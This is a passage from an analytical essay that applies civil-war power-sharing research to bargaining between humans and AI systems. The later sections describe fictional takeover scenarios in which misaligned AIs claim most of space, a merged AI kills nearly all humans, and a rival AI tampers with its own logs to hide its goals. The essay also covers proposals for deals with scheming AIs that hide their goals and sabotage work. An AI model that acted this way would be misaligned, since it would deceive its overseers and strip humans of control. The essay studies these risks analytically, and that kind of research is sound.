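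Under the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, parties choose ministries in turn by the D'Hondt formula, and neither community is given a fixed number. The formula divides each party's Assembly seats by one more than the number of ministries it already has, and the party with the highest result picks next. After the first election, the four largest parties had 28, 24, 20 and 18 seats and took three, three, two and two of the ten ministries. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, was the smallest of the four, with 17 percent of the seats and 20 percent of the ministries. Its minister of education, Martin McGuinness, was a former IRA commander.

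Because the share follows votes, it adjusts when the population or its opinions change. Catholics were a minority in 1998 but outnumbered Protestants in the 2021 census, and in February 2024 Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin became the first nationalist first minister without any renegotiation. Lebanon, by contrast, changed its six-to-five ratio only after fifteen years of war.

Each community in Northern Ireland has a veto, whatever its share of the population. Important decisions need either a majority in both communities or 60 percent overall with at least 40 percent in each. Thirty members could demand such a vote on any other matter by signing a petition of concern. The first minister and deputy first minister have equal powers, and if either resigns, the other loses office too.

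The British and Irish governments guaranteed the agreement by treaty, and the United States supplied the chairman of the talks, George Mitchell. The parties expected paramilitary groups to disarm within two years, but the IRA did not finish until September 2005. In Walter's theory, disarmament is the moment of greatest danger. The order of steps reduced that danger here, because Sinn Féin entered government before the IRA had given up any weapons. London and Dublin were also powerful enough to stop either side from exploiting a delay. But unionists resented sharing office with an armed opponent, and London suspended the institutions four times between 2000 and 2002, the last time for more than four years.

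Later collapses were unrelated to weapons. Sinn Féin brought the government down in 2017 over a mismanaged energy subsidy, and the largest unionist party did so in 2022 over post-Brexit trade rules. Restoring the shared government took two to three years each time. Altogether, Northern Ireland has lacked one for more than a third of the time since December 1999. During these gaps British ministers or civil servants ran the province, and the war did not return.

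### Guarantees with an end date

Some settlements set an end date for a guarantee. Johnson's theory of pre-emptive defection implies that this is dangerous, because a group that expects to lose its posts may go back to war while it still can. Zimbabwe and Colombia show that both sides can honour an expiry clause, although the group may have little left afterwards.

White people were about 3 percent of Zimbabwe's population in 1980. The white government, which had ruled the country as Rhodesia, faced sanctions and a guerrilla war it could not win, but its army was undefeated and white farmers and firms dominated the economy. The settlement signed at Lancaster House in London in December 1979 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for a separate roll of white, Asian and mixed-race voters. For seven years, parliament could abolish these seats only by a unanimous vote. A similar clause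 protected private property against most seizures for ten years.

Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU, won 57 seats in Zimbabwe's 1980 election. It needed 70 votes to change parts of the constitution other than the reserved white seats, so the 20 white members could block those amendments if the rival nationalist party, which also had 20 seats, refused too. The white seats were guaranteed for seven years, and Mugabe waited until that period ended, even though he was angry when white voters gave 15 of the seats to the party of the former prime minister, Ian Smith, in 1985. Parliament abolished the white seats in 1987. The remaining members chose replacements, about half of whom were white people on good terms with the government.

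White Zimbabweans kept their property for longer. About 6,000 white farmers held roughly 40 percent of the country's land at independence, and the government needed their exports. The legal protection ended in 1990, but large-scale seizures began only in 2000, when Mugabe had lost a referendum and needed to reward veterans of the war. Within a few years only several hundred white farmers remained on their land. In 2020 the government promised 3.5 billion dollars in compensation for buildings and other improvements, but not for the land, and it began paying in 2025, mostly in bonds. The farmers' economic usefulness thus protected them for a decade after the legal protection expired, until Mugabe valued his supporters' loyalty more than export income.

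Colombia's FARC rebels had about 7,000 fighters when they signed a peace agreement in November 2016, against nearly half a million soldiers and police. The agreement guaranteed their new party five seats in each chamber of Congress for two terms, about 3.5 percent of all seats, regardless of its share of the vote. The party won well under half of one percent of the vote in the 2018 and 2022 elections and would have had no seats without the guarantee.

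The seats lapsed when a new Congress began its term on 20 July 2026. The party, now called Comunes, then had to follow the same rules as any other, including winning at least 3 percent of the vote to keep its legal status. Its leaders are still protected by a special peace court, which can sentence those who admit their crimes to work that benefits victims instead of prison. In September 2025 the court sentenced seven former commanders to eight years of such work for kidnapping. The constitutional court has ruled that governments must carry out the agreement in good faith until 2030.

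Ten seats in Congress would hardly have been enough to persuade the FARC to disarm. It had lost more than half its strength since the early 2000s, so it had little to gain from more war, and many of its leaders faced long prison sentences if they fought on. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, still took up arms again in 2019 with other former commanders and accused the state of betrayal. Gunmen have killed more than 400 former fighters since the agreement, and the seats in Congress did little to protect them.

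Two other settlements contain vaguer promises that their guarantees will end. The Taif Agreement called for a national committee to plan the abolition of sectarian politics in Lebanon, but the parties never carried out the plan. Burundi's 2018 constitution ordered a review and left the result open. Vandeginste and Raffoul warn that ending power-sharing can cause instability unless the process is inclusive and transparent. A fixed date is easier to enforce but applies even if the weaker group is not yet safe. A review can consider the group's safety, but the stronger side may control the review, as the ruling party does in Burundi.

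### Why these shares lasted

| Group | Share of population | Guaranteed share | Outside guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutsi in Burundi | About 14% | 40% of cabinet and Assembly, 50% of army | African mediators, UN troops until 2006 | Quotas kept, veto lost in 2018 |
| Christians in Lebanon | Just over 50% in 1932, about a third now | 55% of parliament, then 50% | Syria until 2005 | Parity kept |
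| Serbs in Bosnia | 31% | 49% of territory, a third of the presidency | NATO, then EU troops, and the High Representative | Kept |
| Nationalists in Northern Ireland | Just over 40% in 1998 | Ministries by seats won, equal veto | Britain and Ireland | Kept, with long gaps |
| Whites in Zimbabwe | About 3% | 20% of the lower house for seven years | Britain, until independence | Honoured, then ended |
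| Former FARC in Colombia | Under 0.1% | About 3.5% of Congress for eight years | UN monitors | Honoured, then ended |

Every settlement in the table had outside backing when the parties signed it. The shares in Burundi and Lebanon have lasted about twenty years since foreign troops left, which suggests that a guarantor matters most at the start, while the parties are disarming and building new institutions. Tajikistan and Rwanda also had outside guarantors, so outside support alone cannot explain why the shares lasted in Burundi and Lebanon.

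A place in the army protected the Tutsi, the Lebanese Christians and the Bosnian Serbs, because a government that attacked them would have had to rely on soldiers from the same group. The former FARC got no place in the army, and nationalists in Northern Ireland got places only in the police, which had to recruit equal numbers of Catholics and others between 2001 and 2011. The Catholic share of the force rose from about 8 percent to about 30 percent and has hardly changed since that requirement ended.

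A veto can protect the weaker side's other guarantees, but only if the people who hold it answer to that side. Serb members of Bosnia's parliament answer to Serb voters and often block laws. Tutsi members of Burundi's Assembly answered to the ruling party and never used their veto, which disappeared in 2018 without resistance. Burundi's proportional quotas survived, partly because they no longer limited the ruling party.

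These shares have lasted for different reasons. Republika Srpska keeps its share because it could do great harm if anyone tried to take it. Christian seats in Lebanon survive partly because the groups that might claim them distrust each other, and Tutsi posts in Burundi because the ruling party gives up little by allowing them. Of the three, only Republika Srpska's share closely reflects the strength of the group that holds it.

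### The costs of entrenched shares

Groups that can block decisions often do so. Lebanon had no president from May 2014 to October 2016 and again from October 2022 to January 2025, because no bloc could elect its candidate and several preferred a vacancy to a rival's victory. Parties also use vetoes on matters that have little to do with the original conflict. In November 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party blocked it with a petition of concern. The British parliament legalised it in 2019, while the Assembly was not sitting. Under a later reform, such a petition needs support from more than one party.

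Fixed shares also disadvantage people who belong to none of the named groups. Only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can join Bosnia's presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, won a case against this rule at the European Court of Human Rights in 2009, but Bosnia's parties have still not agreed on an amendment. In Lebanon, every seat in parliament is reserved for a particular sect. In Northern Ireland, the votes of members who call themselves neither unionist nor nationalist count for less in cross-community decisions, although Alliance, a party of such members, won 17 of the 90 seats in 2022.

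Burundi's government does not record ethnicity in its censuses. The Burundi Times' *UN reviews Burundi's Ethnic Quota System amid progress reports* reports that a UN committee on racial discrimination complained that this makes it hard to track inequalities affecting the Twa. The government pointed to the Twa's three members of parliament and three senators, but reserved seats do not show how ordinary Twa are faring.

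Nathan discusses the legal scholar Hallie Ludsin's argument that combining a peace treaty with a constitution may weaken both. A treaty records the compromises needed to stop a war, whereas a constitution should rest on a lasting agreement about how people want to be governed. Nathan replies that a constitution that caused the war, as in apartheid South Africa, has to change before peace is possible. Ludsin's concern still fits Bosnia and Lebanon, where any reform of the shares of power needs the votes of politicians who hold office because of those shares.

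## Proposals and scenarios for a human share in a merged AI order

Humans and AI systems have never negotiated a settlement, so the writing on a human share consists of a few arguments, some fictional forecasts, and experiments in which AI systems bargain with one another. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is closest to the literature on civil war. It applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about equally powerful.

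He leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humans, because people who step on an anthill do not bargain with the ants. In the terms used earlier, the stronger side concedes at most the weaker side's chance of victory plus what the stronger side would itself lose by fighting, and here both would be close to zero. Any human share would then have to come from a deal made while humans could still do damage, or from AI systems that wanted humans to have one.

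Goldstein sees two routes to war. AI systems might build their own government, starting with strikes and mutual protection schemes. Or they might live inside existing states with fewer rights than humans, and the two would resemble "two ethnic groups occupying the same country". He thinks this could lead to civil war, especially in a weak state, and that an AI victory could produce an AI state. Here the AI systems are the excluded group and humans hold the government.

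AI systems could become stronger than humans. More data and computing power make them more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may start to improve themselves. Humans can foresee that AI systems will later demand better terms, so they may prefer to fight early. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that gradual shifts in power are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their bargain as they go.

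Some disputes would be about power itself. Goldstein's examples are whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off switch. An AI system that accepts an off switch has in effect disarmed, so compromise here runs into the problem Walter found in civil wars. Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning. Test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and people who think of AI as a mere tool may put their own chance at 100 percent.

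He proposes several remedies:

- better measurement of AI capabilities, and limits on how fast they grow;
- territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have borders to respect;
- property and contract rights, so that AI systems can trade and have something to lose by fighting;
- citizenship in existing democracies, or a democratic state of their own.

A separate territory would be dispersive power-sharing, and citizenship would be inclusive power-sharing. Goldstein's case for democracy is that democracies almost never fight each other, but that record comes from states whose voters die in wars and pay for them, and AI voters might do neither. Limits on growth would address the shift in power directly, but somebody would have to enforce them on every developer, so this remedy needs a guarantor too.

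### A settlement that gives the weaker side three-quarters

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional forecast that includes a full set of settlement terms. In it, two misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of their makers, settle with a third system, Elara-3, which serves the United States.

- **Earth** stays with Elara-3, because the other two care little about it.
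- **Space** goes 50 percent to the misaligned Deep-2, 25 percent to the misaligned Agent-4, and 25 percent to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies.
- **The enforcer** is a new AI, Consensus-1, which all three design together. It runs on most of the world's AI chips, and the new chips can run nothing else.
- **The interim** lasts about a year, while factories make those chips. For the first few months, governments shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power.
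- **A public arms-control treaty** hides the division of space from everyone except the top of the American government.

The misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at 10 percent, yet they receive 75 percent of space. A side concedes at most its opponent's chance of victory plus its own cost of war, so avoiding war must be worth at least 65 percent of the prize to the human side. At exactly 65 percent, the misaligned AIs would get the whole gain from peace. If the two sides split that gain evenly, the human side's cost of war would have to exceed the AIs' by 130 percent of the prize, which means the human side would rather hand over everything than fight.

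The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the misaligned AIs ask for more than their strength warrants, and gives two reasons why they get it. Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war, and like the humans it represents, it would rather have a small certain share than risk losing everything. The table isolates the second reason by leaving out destruction, and shows the smallest certain share of space that the human side would accept instead of a 90 percent chance of getting all of it.

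| How the human side values resources | Smallest share it accepts | Most it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts the same | 90% | 10% |
| By their square root | 81% | 19% |
| By their logarithm, if the loser keeps a ten-thousandth | 40% | 60% |
| By their logarithm, if the loser keeps a millionth | 25% | 75% |

A side that values resources by their logarithm gains as much from going from 1 unit to 10 as from 10 to 100. Caution alone can justify the split only if the human side values resources this way and expects defeat to leave it with a millionth or less of the resources at stake. Defeat could leave it with that little, since Earth is a far smaller fraction of the reachable universe, but logarithmic value is a strong assumption about what people want.

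The 65 percent figure is also based on space alone. If Earth makes up half of what the human side cares about, that side keeps that half and a quarter of the rest, or 62.5 percent in all, and a cost of war of 27.5 percent is enough to justify the deal. The settlement looks much less lopsided if the two sides want different things.

The human quarter goes to the United States and its allies, not to all humans. China's government, whose own AI bargains without its knowledge, later falls. Like the Tutsi civilians whom the Arusha Accords left unprotected, most people in the scenario are not parties to the settlement. The AIs are only fairly certain that they have built the terms into Consensus-1. The scenario explores the version in which the deal holds, largely because that version was easier to model.

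### Two earlier treaty AIs

Consensus-1 first appeared in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the same team. Scott Alexander, who described the value handshake, co-wrote it. The scenario has two endings, and each contains a treaty AI of that name.

In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, that will supposedly want both countries to flourish, and the two governments agree and replace their old systems with it. Consensus-1 inherits only the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Humans live in great comfort until it finds them an impediment and kills nearly all of them. The merger is a real compromise between the two AIs, but neither wanted humans to have a share.

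In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned with its makers and stronger than its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2. Safer-4 therefore gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to put the treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining. Once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, anyone in either country who wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

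The stronger side gets the larger share in the 2025 ending and the smaller one in the 2026 scenario. The enforcer is almost the same in both, but the two scenarios rest on different judgments of how much each side feared a war. Neither includes a calculation that would settle which split is more likely.

In a reply to *AI 2027*, a writer named Gatlen doubts that two AI systems could merge in this way. The weaker one could not check whether the stronger was deceiving it while they designed the successor. An AI's goals are also spread through its whole network, and Gatlen thinks that extracting and transferring them to a successor would probably take more than a year. The first objection applies to both endings, but the second applies mainly to the race ending, because an enforcer needs to know only the terms of the deal.

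Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose that a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, while the stronger would win 40 percent of the time and the weaker 10 percent. They could agree to a lottery with an 80 percent chance of deleting the weaker and a 20 percent chance of deleting the stronger, which would double each side's chance of survival. Gatlen admits that nobody would be there to enforce the result, which is also Powell's objection to drawing lots. A lottery would also suit humans badly. If the value they get from resources grows with the square root of the amount, a 20 percent chance of everything is worth no more to them than a guaranteed 4 percent share.

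### Weight and share

A merged order can protect human interests by giving human goals a *weight* in what the successor tries to achieve, as in the value handshake, or by reserving a *share* of resources for humans. A 60 percent weight can be very different from a 60 percent share, though Alexander's example treats them as the same.

Suppose the successor devotes a fraction *x* of all resources to human goals and the rest to the AI's goals. It chooses *x* to maximise

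*w* × (human utility from *x*) + (1 − *w*) × (AI utility from 1 − *x*),

where *w* is the weight on human goals. Let *w* be 0.25.

1. If both utilities are linear, so that every unit counts the same, the sum is 0.25*x* + 0.75(1 − *x*), or 0.75 − 0.5*x*. It is highest when *x* is zero, and humans get nothing.
2. If both are square roots, the successor shifts resources until one more unit adds as much on either side. This happens when 0.25/√*x* equals 0.75/√(1 − *x*), so 1 − *x* is nine times *x* and humans get 10 percent.
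3. If both are logarithms, the condition is that 0.25/*x* equals 0.75/(1 − *x*). Then 1 − *x* is three times *x*, and humans get 25 percent.

A weight may also lose its value as circumstances change. The last column of the table shows the human share if the AI side finds a way to get four times as much from each unit of resources.

| Both utilities | Human share at a weight of 0.25 | Weight needed for a 25% share | Human share after the AI side's improvement |
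|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | None works reliably | 0% |
| Square root | 10% | 0.37 | 2.7% |
| Logarithm | 25% | 0.25 | 25% |

In the square-root case, humans lose almost three-quarters of their share even though the successor follows the agreement exactly. With linear utilities, humans get everything if their weight is above one half and nothing if it is below.

The parties must also agree on units for utility, which has no natural scale. If both sides have logarithmic utility, doubling the scale of the AI's utility cuts the human share from 25 percent to 14 percent. Each side would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much it cares before a merger.

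A written quota instead limits what the successor may do. If the successor must leave a quarter of all resources for humans, their share doesn't depend on the shape of the utility functions or on how productive the AI side becomes. But the quota must define what counts as a resource and who decides how to use the human share. Burundi's ruling party kept to the quotas while choosing which Tutsi filled them, and an AI that controlled the human quarter could likewise meet its quota while deciding how to use those resources.

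A weight can be better than a quota if the two sides want different things. Suppose humans care nine times as much about Earth as about the rest of the universe, while the AI cares almost entirely about the rest. Even with linear utilities and a weight of 0.25 for humans, the successor would give them Earth, because they value it far more than the AI does. Humans would then get 90 percent of what they want. A quota of a quarter of everything would give them 25 percent, unless they could trade. The safest terms might combine a weight with a fixed minimum that includes Earth.

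### Deals made before the outcome is known

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for settling early. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining an AI lead that gives the winner 10,000 units of future resources and leaves the other with 1. Both value resources by their logarithm, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. Giving each 100 units leaves 9,800, or 98 percent of the total, as the gain from a deal.

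The gain from settling shrinks as the odds become clearer. It is 60 percent of the total when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 9 percent when the chance is 99 percent. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. Today's best estimate of the odds already reflects what the parties expect to learn, so on average the gain can only fall as they learn more. Forethought concludes that the weaker side should want to settle soon and can compensate the stronger side for not waiting.

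The calculation depends on both sides disliking risk. If the AI instead valued every unit equally, it would demand about 5,000 units at even odds, while humans would still accept 100. The gain from a deal would then be about 49 percent of the total rather than 98, and the human share could be anything from 1 to 50 percent. The side less averse to risk can claim most of the gain.

Forethought considers several ways to enforce such a deal. The parties could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, but one of them might secretly build a decisive technology. They could set an expiry date, but whoever was stronger by then would dictate the new terms, as in transitional power-sharing. They could give AI systems the power to punish violations even when doing so no longer served anyone's interest. Or they could build a joint enforcer or merge some of their functions, as European Union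 members did with trade policy. Joint enforcers have always been tempting to capture, but Forethought hopes that AI could make one that is hard to tamper with and easy to inspect. Forethought is unsure whether any of these approaches would work.

People might also sign away too much before they understood what they were giving up. In the 1990s Russia gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for very little. Forethought suggests a cap on the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps 10 percent, and a way to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them.

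Contract law has older tools for dealing with an unpredictable future. Lawyers write options, loose standards such as "reasonable effort", duties to renegotiate, and arbitration clauses. Courts may also release a party if circumstances change drastically. Each of these leaves part of the decision until people know more. They suit parties who will still be roughly equal by then, but a party that has become much stronger can use the same flexibility to rewrite the deal.

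Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns a bargain in which humans are the stronger side. A "schemer" is an AI that hides goals its makers did not intend. An early schemer would have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and a more capable successor with different goals would soon replace it. Humans could offer to compensate it for revealing its misalignment, ending its sabotage and helping to make later systems safe.

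An invented example shows why both sides might accept a deal. Without one, humans have a 60 percent chance of keeping control, and the early AI expects 1 percent of future resources. Its help would raise the human chance to 80 percent. If humans promise it 5 percent of the resources in that case, their own expected share rises from 60 to 76 percent. The AI can expect 4 percent if it fully trusts the promise, and it gains as long as it thinks the chance that humans will keep the promise is above one in four.

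Redwood Research sees winning the AI's trust as the main obstacle to a deal. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue, and a company could learn its secrets in talks that the AI will not remember. Researchers also routinely tell AI systems false things in tests, which makes an offer harder to believe. Redwood therefore proposes paying the money into an independent foundation whose trustees would represent the AI. Most of it would stay in escrow until the dangerous period was over and better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word.

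The same group doubts that a deal would satisfy an AI that could take over and always wants more resources, since it would probably ignore any modest offer. The proposal is therefore more about keeping humans strong than about winning them a share once they are weak.

### Language models as bargainers

Experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give some evidence on how these systems treat a weaker partner. None appears to have repeated Tingley's game, in which one side's strength falls after the first offer. The nearest match is an experiment on the hold-up problem, where one side must make an investment it cannot take back and then depends on the other for its reward.

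*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play a seller and a buyer. The seller could spend 8,000 dollars to adapt a product, which raised its value to the buyer from 10,000 to 22,000 dollars. Once the seller had spent the money, the buyer could offer almost nothing. In some games, a contract let the buyer purchase the product for 15,000 dollars. The paper compared the models with people who played a game with the same structure in a 2011 experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

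| Contract | People who invested | AI sellers who invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Purchase at a fixed price, but the buyer may decline and make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Purchase at a fixed price or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |

People put some trust in a promise that the buyer was free to abandon, but the AI agents put none in it. The agents were right to distrust each other, since no AI buyer offered more than 1,000 dollars when asked what it would pay for an adapted product. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change any investment decision. This suggests that a guarantee of a human share may be worthless against such agents if the stronger side can reopen it, but may work very well if it cannot. However, each game was played once, with every payoff stated, so reputation had no chance to matter.

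*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation between players of unequal strength. Two copies of the same model crossed a board by paying coloured chips. On 40 of the 80 boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed its help. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, and they broke about a third of these promises on average, with rates from 1 percent for one model to 94 percent for another. Without binding contracts, none of the six models ever left both players better off on the unequal boards than they would have been alone.

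When software enforced contracts about particular moves, the weaker player's reward rose by 68 percent, and the stronger player's did not change significantly. Contracts about the final points were harsher. On 39 percent of the boards, only one player received any points from the other, and the stronger player did best with take-it-or-leave-it offers. The type of guarantee thus affected the weaker side's share as well as its safety. The models were smaller or older than those Yao and colleagues used, and some may have missed chances to exploit their position.

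Other weak models misjudged their position badly. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied each side's fallback options and time pressure in price negotiations. Most models ignored these differences, and they tended to concede more when their bargaining position was strong than when it was weak. The newest models in the hold-up game, by contrast, followed the incentives exactly. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but if more capable agents calculate better, their settlements should reflect bargaining strength more closely than those of today's weaker models.

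Strength may still not decide everything. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supplies, found that the division of the gains depended about as much on which company had made each model as on how capable the model was. Anyone who sends an AI to negotiate a share therefore partly determines their bargaining power by choosing which company's model to use.

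## Where the civil-war evidence applies to an AI merger and where it does not

Rebels lose strength when they hand in their weapons, but they can avoid that loss by refusing to sign. Humans facing AI systems that keep improving may not have this choice, because their chance of winning a conflict could fall whether or not they sign an agreement. If so, their problem would be worse than the rebels', and they would have a stronger reason to prefer a merger to a treaty.

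### Strength that falls with or without a deal

In the earlier disarmament calculation, two sides divide a prize of 1 in every period, a prize one period away is worth 90 percent of a prize today, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5. Suppose the human side has a 40 percent chance of winning now but would have only 5 percent one period later.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the human side.
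2. Fighting one period later would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.5 = 0, so the AI side would then have no reason to pay anything to avoid a war.
3. The best peace that humans can count on is the whole of today's prize and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1.

Since 1 is far less than 3.5, the human side should fight rather than accept any treaty. Promises of larger later payments would not help, because humans could not enforce them.

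The strongest argument for merging is that it would remove this obstacle if it fixed the human share for good. A permanent share of 35 percent is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 to humans, the same as they can expect from fighting now. The AI side can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 from a war, so it would concede up to 45 percent. Any permanent human share between 35 and 45 percent would therefore be better for both sides than war.

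Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats a breakdown of bargaining as whatever follows when the two sides stop cooperating, so "fighting" here need not mean war. For humans, it could mean shutting down data centres or halting development while they still can.

A merger would also save the resources that each side spends on staying armed. Powell shows that two states may fight even when their relative strength is stable, if deterring each other forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose that, under a treaty, each side spent 0.06 of the prize in every period on guarding its share. Over time the two would spend 1.2 in total, more than the 1.0 they would together lose in a war, so no division of the prize could leave both better off than fighting.

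The argument assumes that the AI side believes humans would fight. Rebels at a peace table have usually been fighting for years, and the government knows they will continue if the talks fail. Humans, by contrast, would have to threaten, before any conflict had begun, to shut down systems their economies depend on. If the AI side expected them to hesitate, it could wait one period and concede nothing.

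Talking can also be dangerous, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. By Powell's formula, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, no division of the prize is safe from attack once striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. Merger talks might create such an advantage, because each side would have to show the other how its systems work.

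The link between lost strength and broken promises therefore also applies to an AI merger, where it is probably stronger. But the civil-war settlements were made between parties who had already shown that they would fight, so they cannot show whether humans would negotiate in time.

### Binding a successor

The 35 percent is enough only if the successor is certain to keep its terms. If the AI side might rig the design so that humans received their share for one period and nothing afterwards, humans would want a larger share to make up for that risk. But a larger share would also give the AI side more to gain by cheating.

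The table uses the same numbers as before. It assumes that humans who discovered a rigged design would fight with today's odds of winning, and that the AI side would cheat whenever it would gain by cheating.

| Human share | How sure humans must be that the terms will hold | How often checks must catch a rigged design to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 100% | 76% |
| 40% | 86% | 88% |
| 45% | 75% | 100% |

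If humans had a 40 percent share, the checks would have to catch about seven in eight rigged designs. If humans at that share later ran even a 1.6 percent risk of losing everything in each period, they would do no better than by fighting at the start.

AI systems may be able to make promises that people cannot. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes an idea of the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which agents commit to code and read each other's code before they act. A program could accept a 60–40 division only if it finds that the other program will accept it too. A rebel leader had no comparable way to see what a president would do in ten years. The AI side would also have a reason to make its design easy to check, since it needs human consent. In the example, an honest merger at 35 percent would leave it with 6.5, against 5.5 from war, so it could give up nearly a whole period's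 prize to convince humans and still come out ahead.

*Conditional Recall* also lists the weaknesses of such schemes. An agent may be unable to inspect all of the other's code, and the other may change its code after the inspection. The goals of present AI systems are not written in a few readable lines of code. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) runs into the same problem when it examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty. A government could write respect for sovereignty into the document that tells a model how to behave, but training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and nobody yet has a full method for proving to another country that an AI system has a given property.

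Checking is harder still when the stronger party helps to write the design, as Gatlen objected to the mergers in *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government has two AI systems test each other for hidden goals before the settlement. The aligned system becomes confident that its rival is misaligned, but the rival has already tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on the aligned system's behaviour. The human experts find the results ambiguous. Although this is fiction, humans who could not judge a real design themselves would also have to trust an AI to judge it for them, and they would need some way to check that AI as well.

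An honest design might also change later. Mohseni finds that when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, a population of aligned systems stays aligned only as long as something reliably penalises those variants. Monitors, developers who retire a bad model, and customers who stop using it can all do that. A single successor that controlled all its own copies could suppress such variants, but then nobody outside it could penalise the successor.

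How firmly a merger can bind its successor probably depends on how much has to be built into that successor. Enforcing a short list of terms on special hardware looks more feasible than building human interests into the goals of a system that will govern everything. Human history gives little support to the hope that engineering can make such terms permanent. No party could amend Burundi's constitution alone in parliament, but the president got around that limit in 2018 by calling a referendum. Without permanence, the case for merging loses most of its force.

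### An enforcer as guarantor

Walter's remedy for the disarmament problem was an outsider strong enough to punish either side, a role NATO's troops played in Bosnia. A merger that included every major power would leave no such outsider. The proposals therefore have the parties build an enforcer themselves, and it is debatable whether an enforcer built this way would be a guarantor or only another party.

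An AI enforcer would in some ways be better than a human guarantor. Belgium withdrew its soldiers from Rwanda after ten of them died, and mediators in South Sudan found it convenient to work with Machar's replacement. An AI whose only goal was compliance would not fear casualties or pursue other interests. In the AI Futures scenario, Consensus-1 turns out to be an impartial arbiter.

A guarantor in a civil war is based elsewhere and usually leaves the country's government alone, whereas the jointly built enforcer would have more force than its makers. One reader's comment on the AI Futures Project scenario describes Consensus-1 as an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" with robotic police who punish anyone taking resources outside the treaty. A body like that is closer to a new government than to a peacekeeping mission. *Conditional Recall* notes that even a neutral umpire needs limits, citing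 work by Akbarpour and Li on auctions. They showed that many standard auction rules become unworkable when the auctioneer can exploit what the bidders reveal, unless something also binds the auctioneer.

When a human guarantor fails, the parties may still have their own forces. The RPF could still fight after the UN cut its mission in Rwanda. In an AI merger, if the enforcer had replaced the human side's means of defence and then failed, the humans would have nothing to fall back on.

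A merger could also remove the protection that weaker parties get from distrust among stronger ones. Lebanon's Christians keep half of parliament partly because the other groups do not trust each other with the seats. The economist Robin Hanson has hoped that AI systems might similarly keep a common law to protect their own property, which would also protect human property and let humans live on the income from what they own. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* objects that AI systems able to merge their goals would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves. Humans would then lose the protection those laws gave them.

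An enforcer therefore works as a guarantor for the weaker side only if that side can still act against the enforcer when the enforcer breaks the terms. Otherwise the weaker side, which could resist its original opponent, now faces an enforcer it cannot resist.

### What would keep humans useful or dangerous

Many of the guarantees in the case histories lasted while the group that held them was useful, like Zimbabwe's white farmers, or dangerous, like the Bosnian Serbs. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, are a biological example. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently and have survived inside their hosts, but most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus. Mohseni observes that this put the host in control.

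Mohseni's model quantifies this dependence. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI puts no value on human welfare. Its *independence* is the fraction of its full output it could produce without human help. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that humans need at least a fifth of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose also that a smaller share would be enough to keep their labour and institutions going.

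- If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output alone, trade works. Giving humans a fifth leaves it with 80 percent.
- If it could produce 90 percent alone, it does better by giving humans nothing.
- If it needed no help at all, humans could hold on to their fifth only by threatening to destroy more than a fifth of its output.

The human threat to do damage weakens as the AI grows. Humans able to do 30 units of damage could deter an AI that produces 100 units. If the AI produced 1,000, the same damage would be only 3 percent of its output. But the share that humans need also shrinks as technology improves. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, 1 percent of them would be enough to restore the old standard of living. An AI with no reason to give humans anything would still refuse them the 1 percent.

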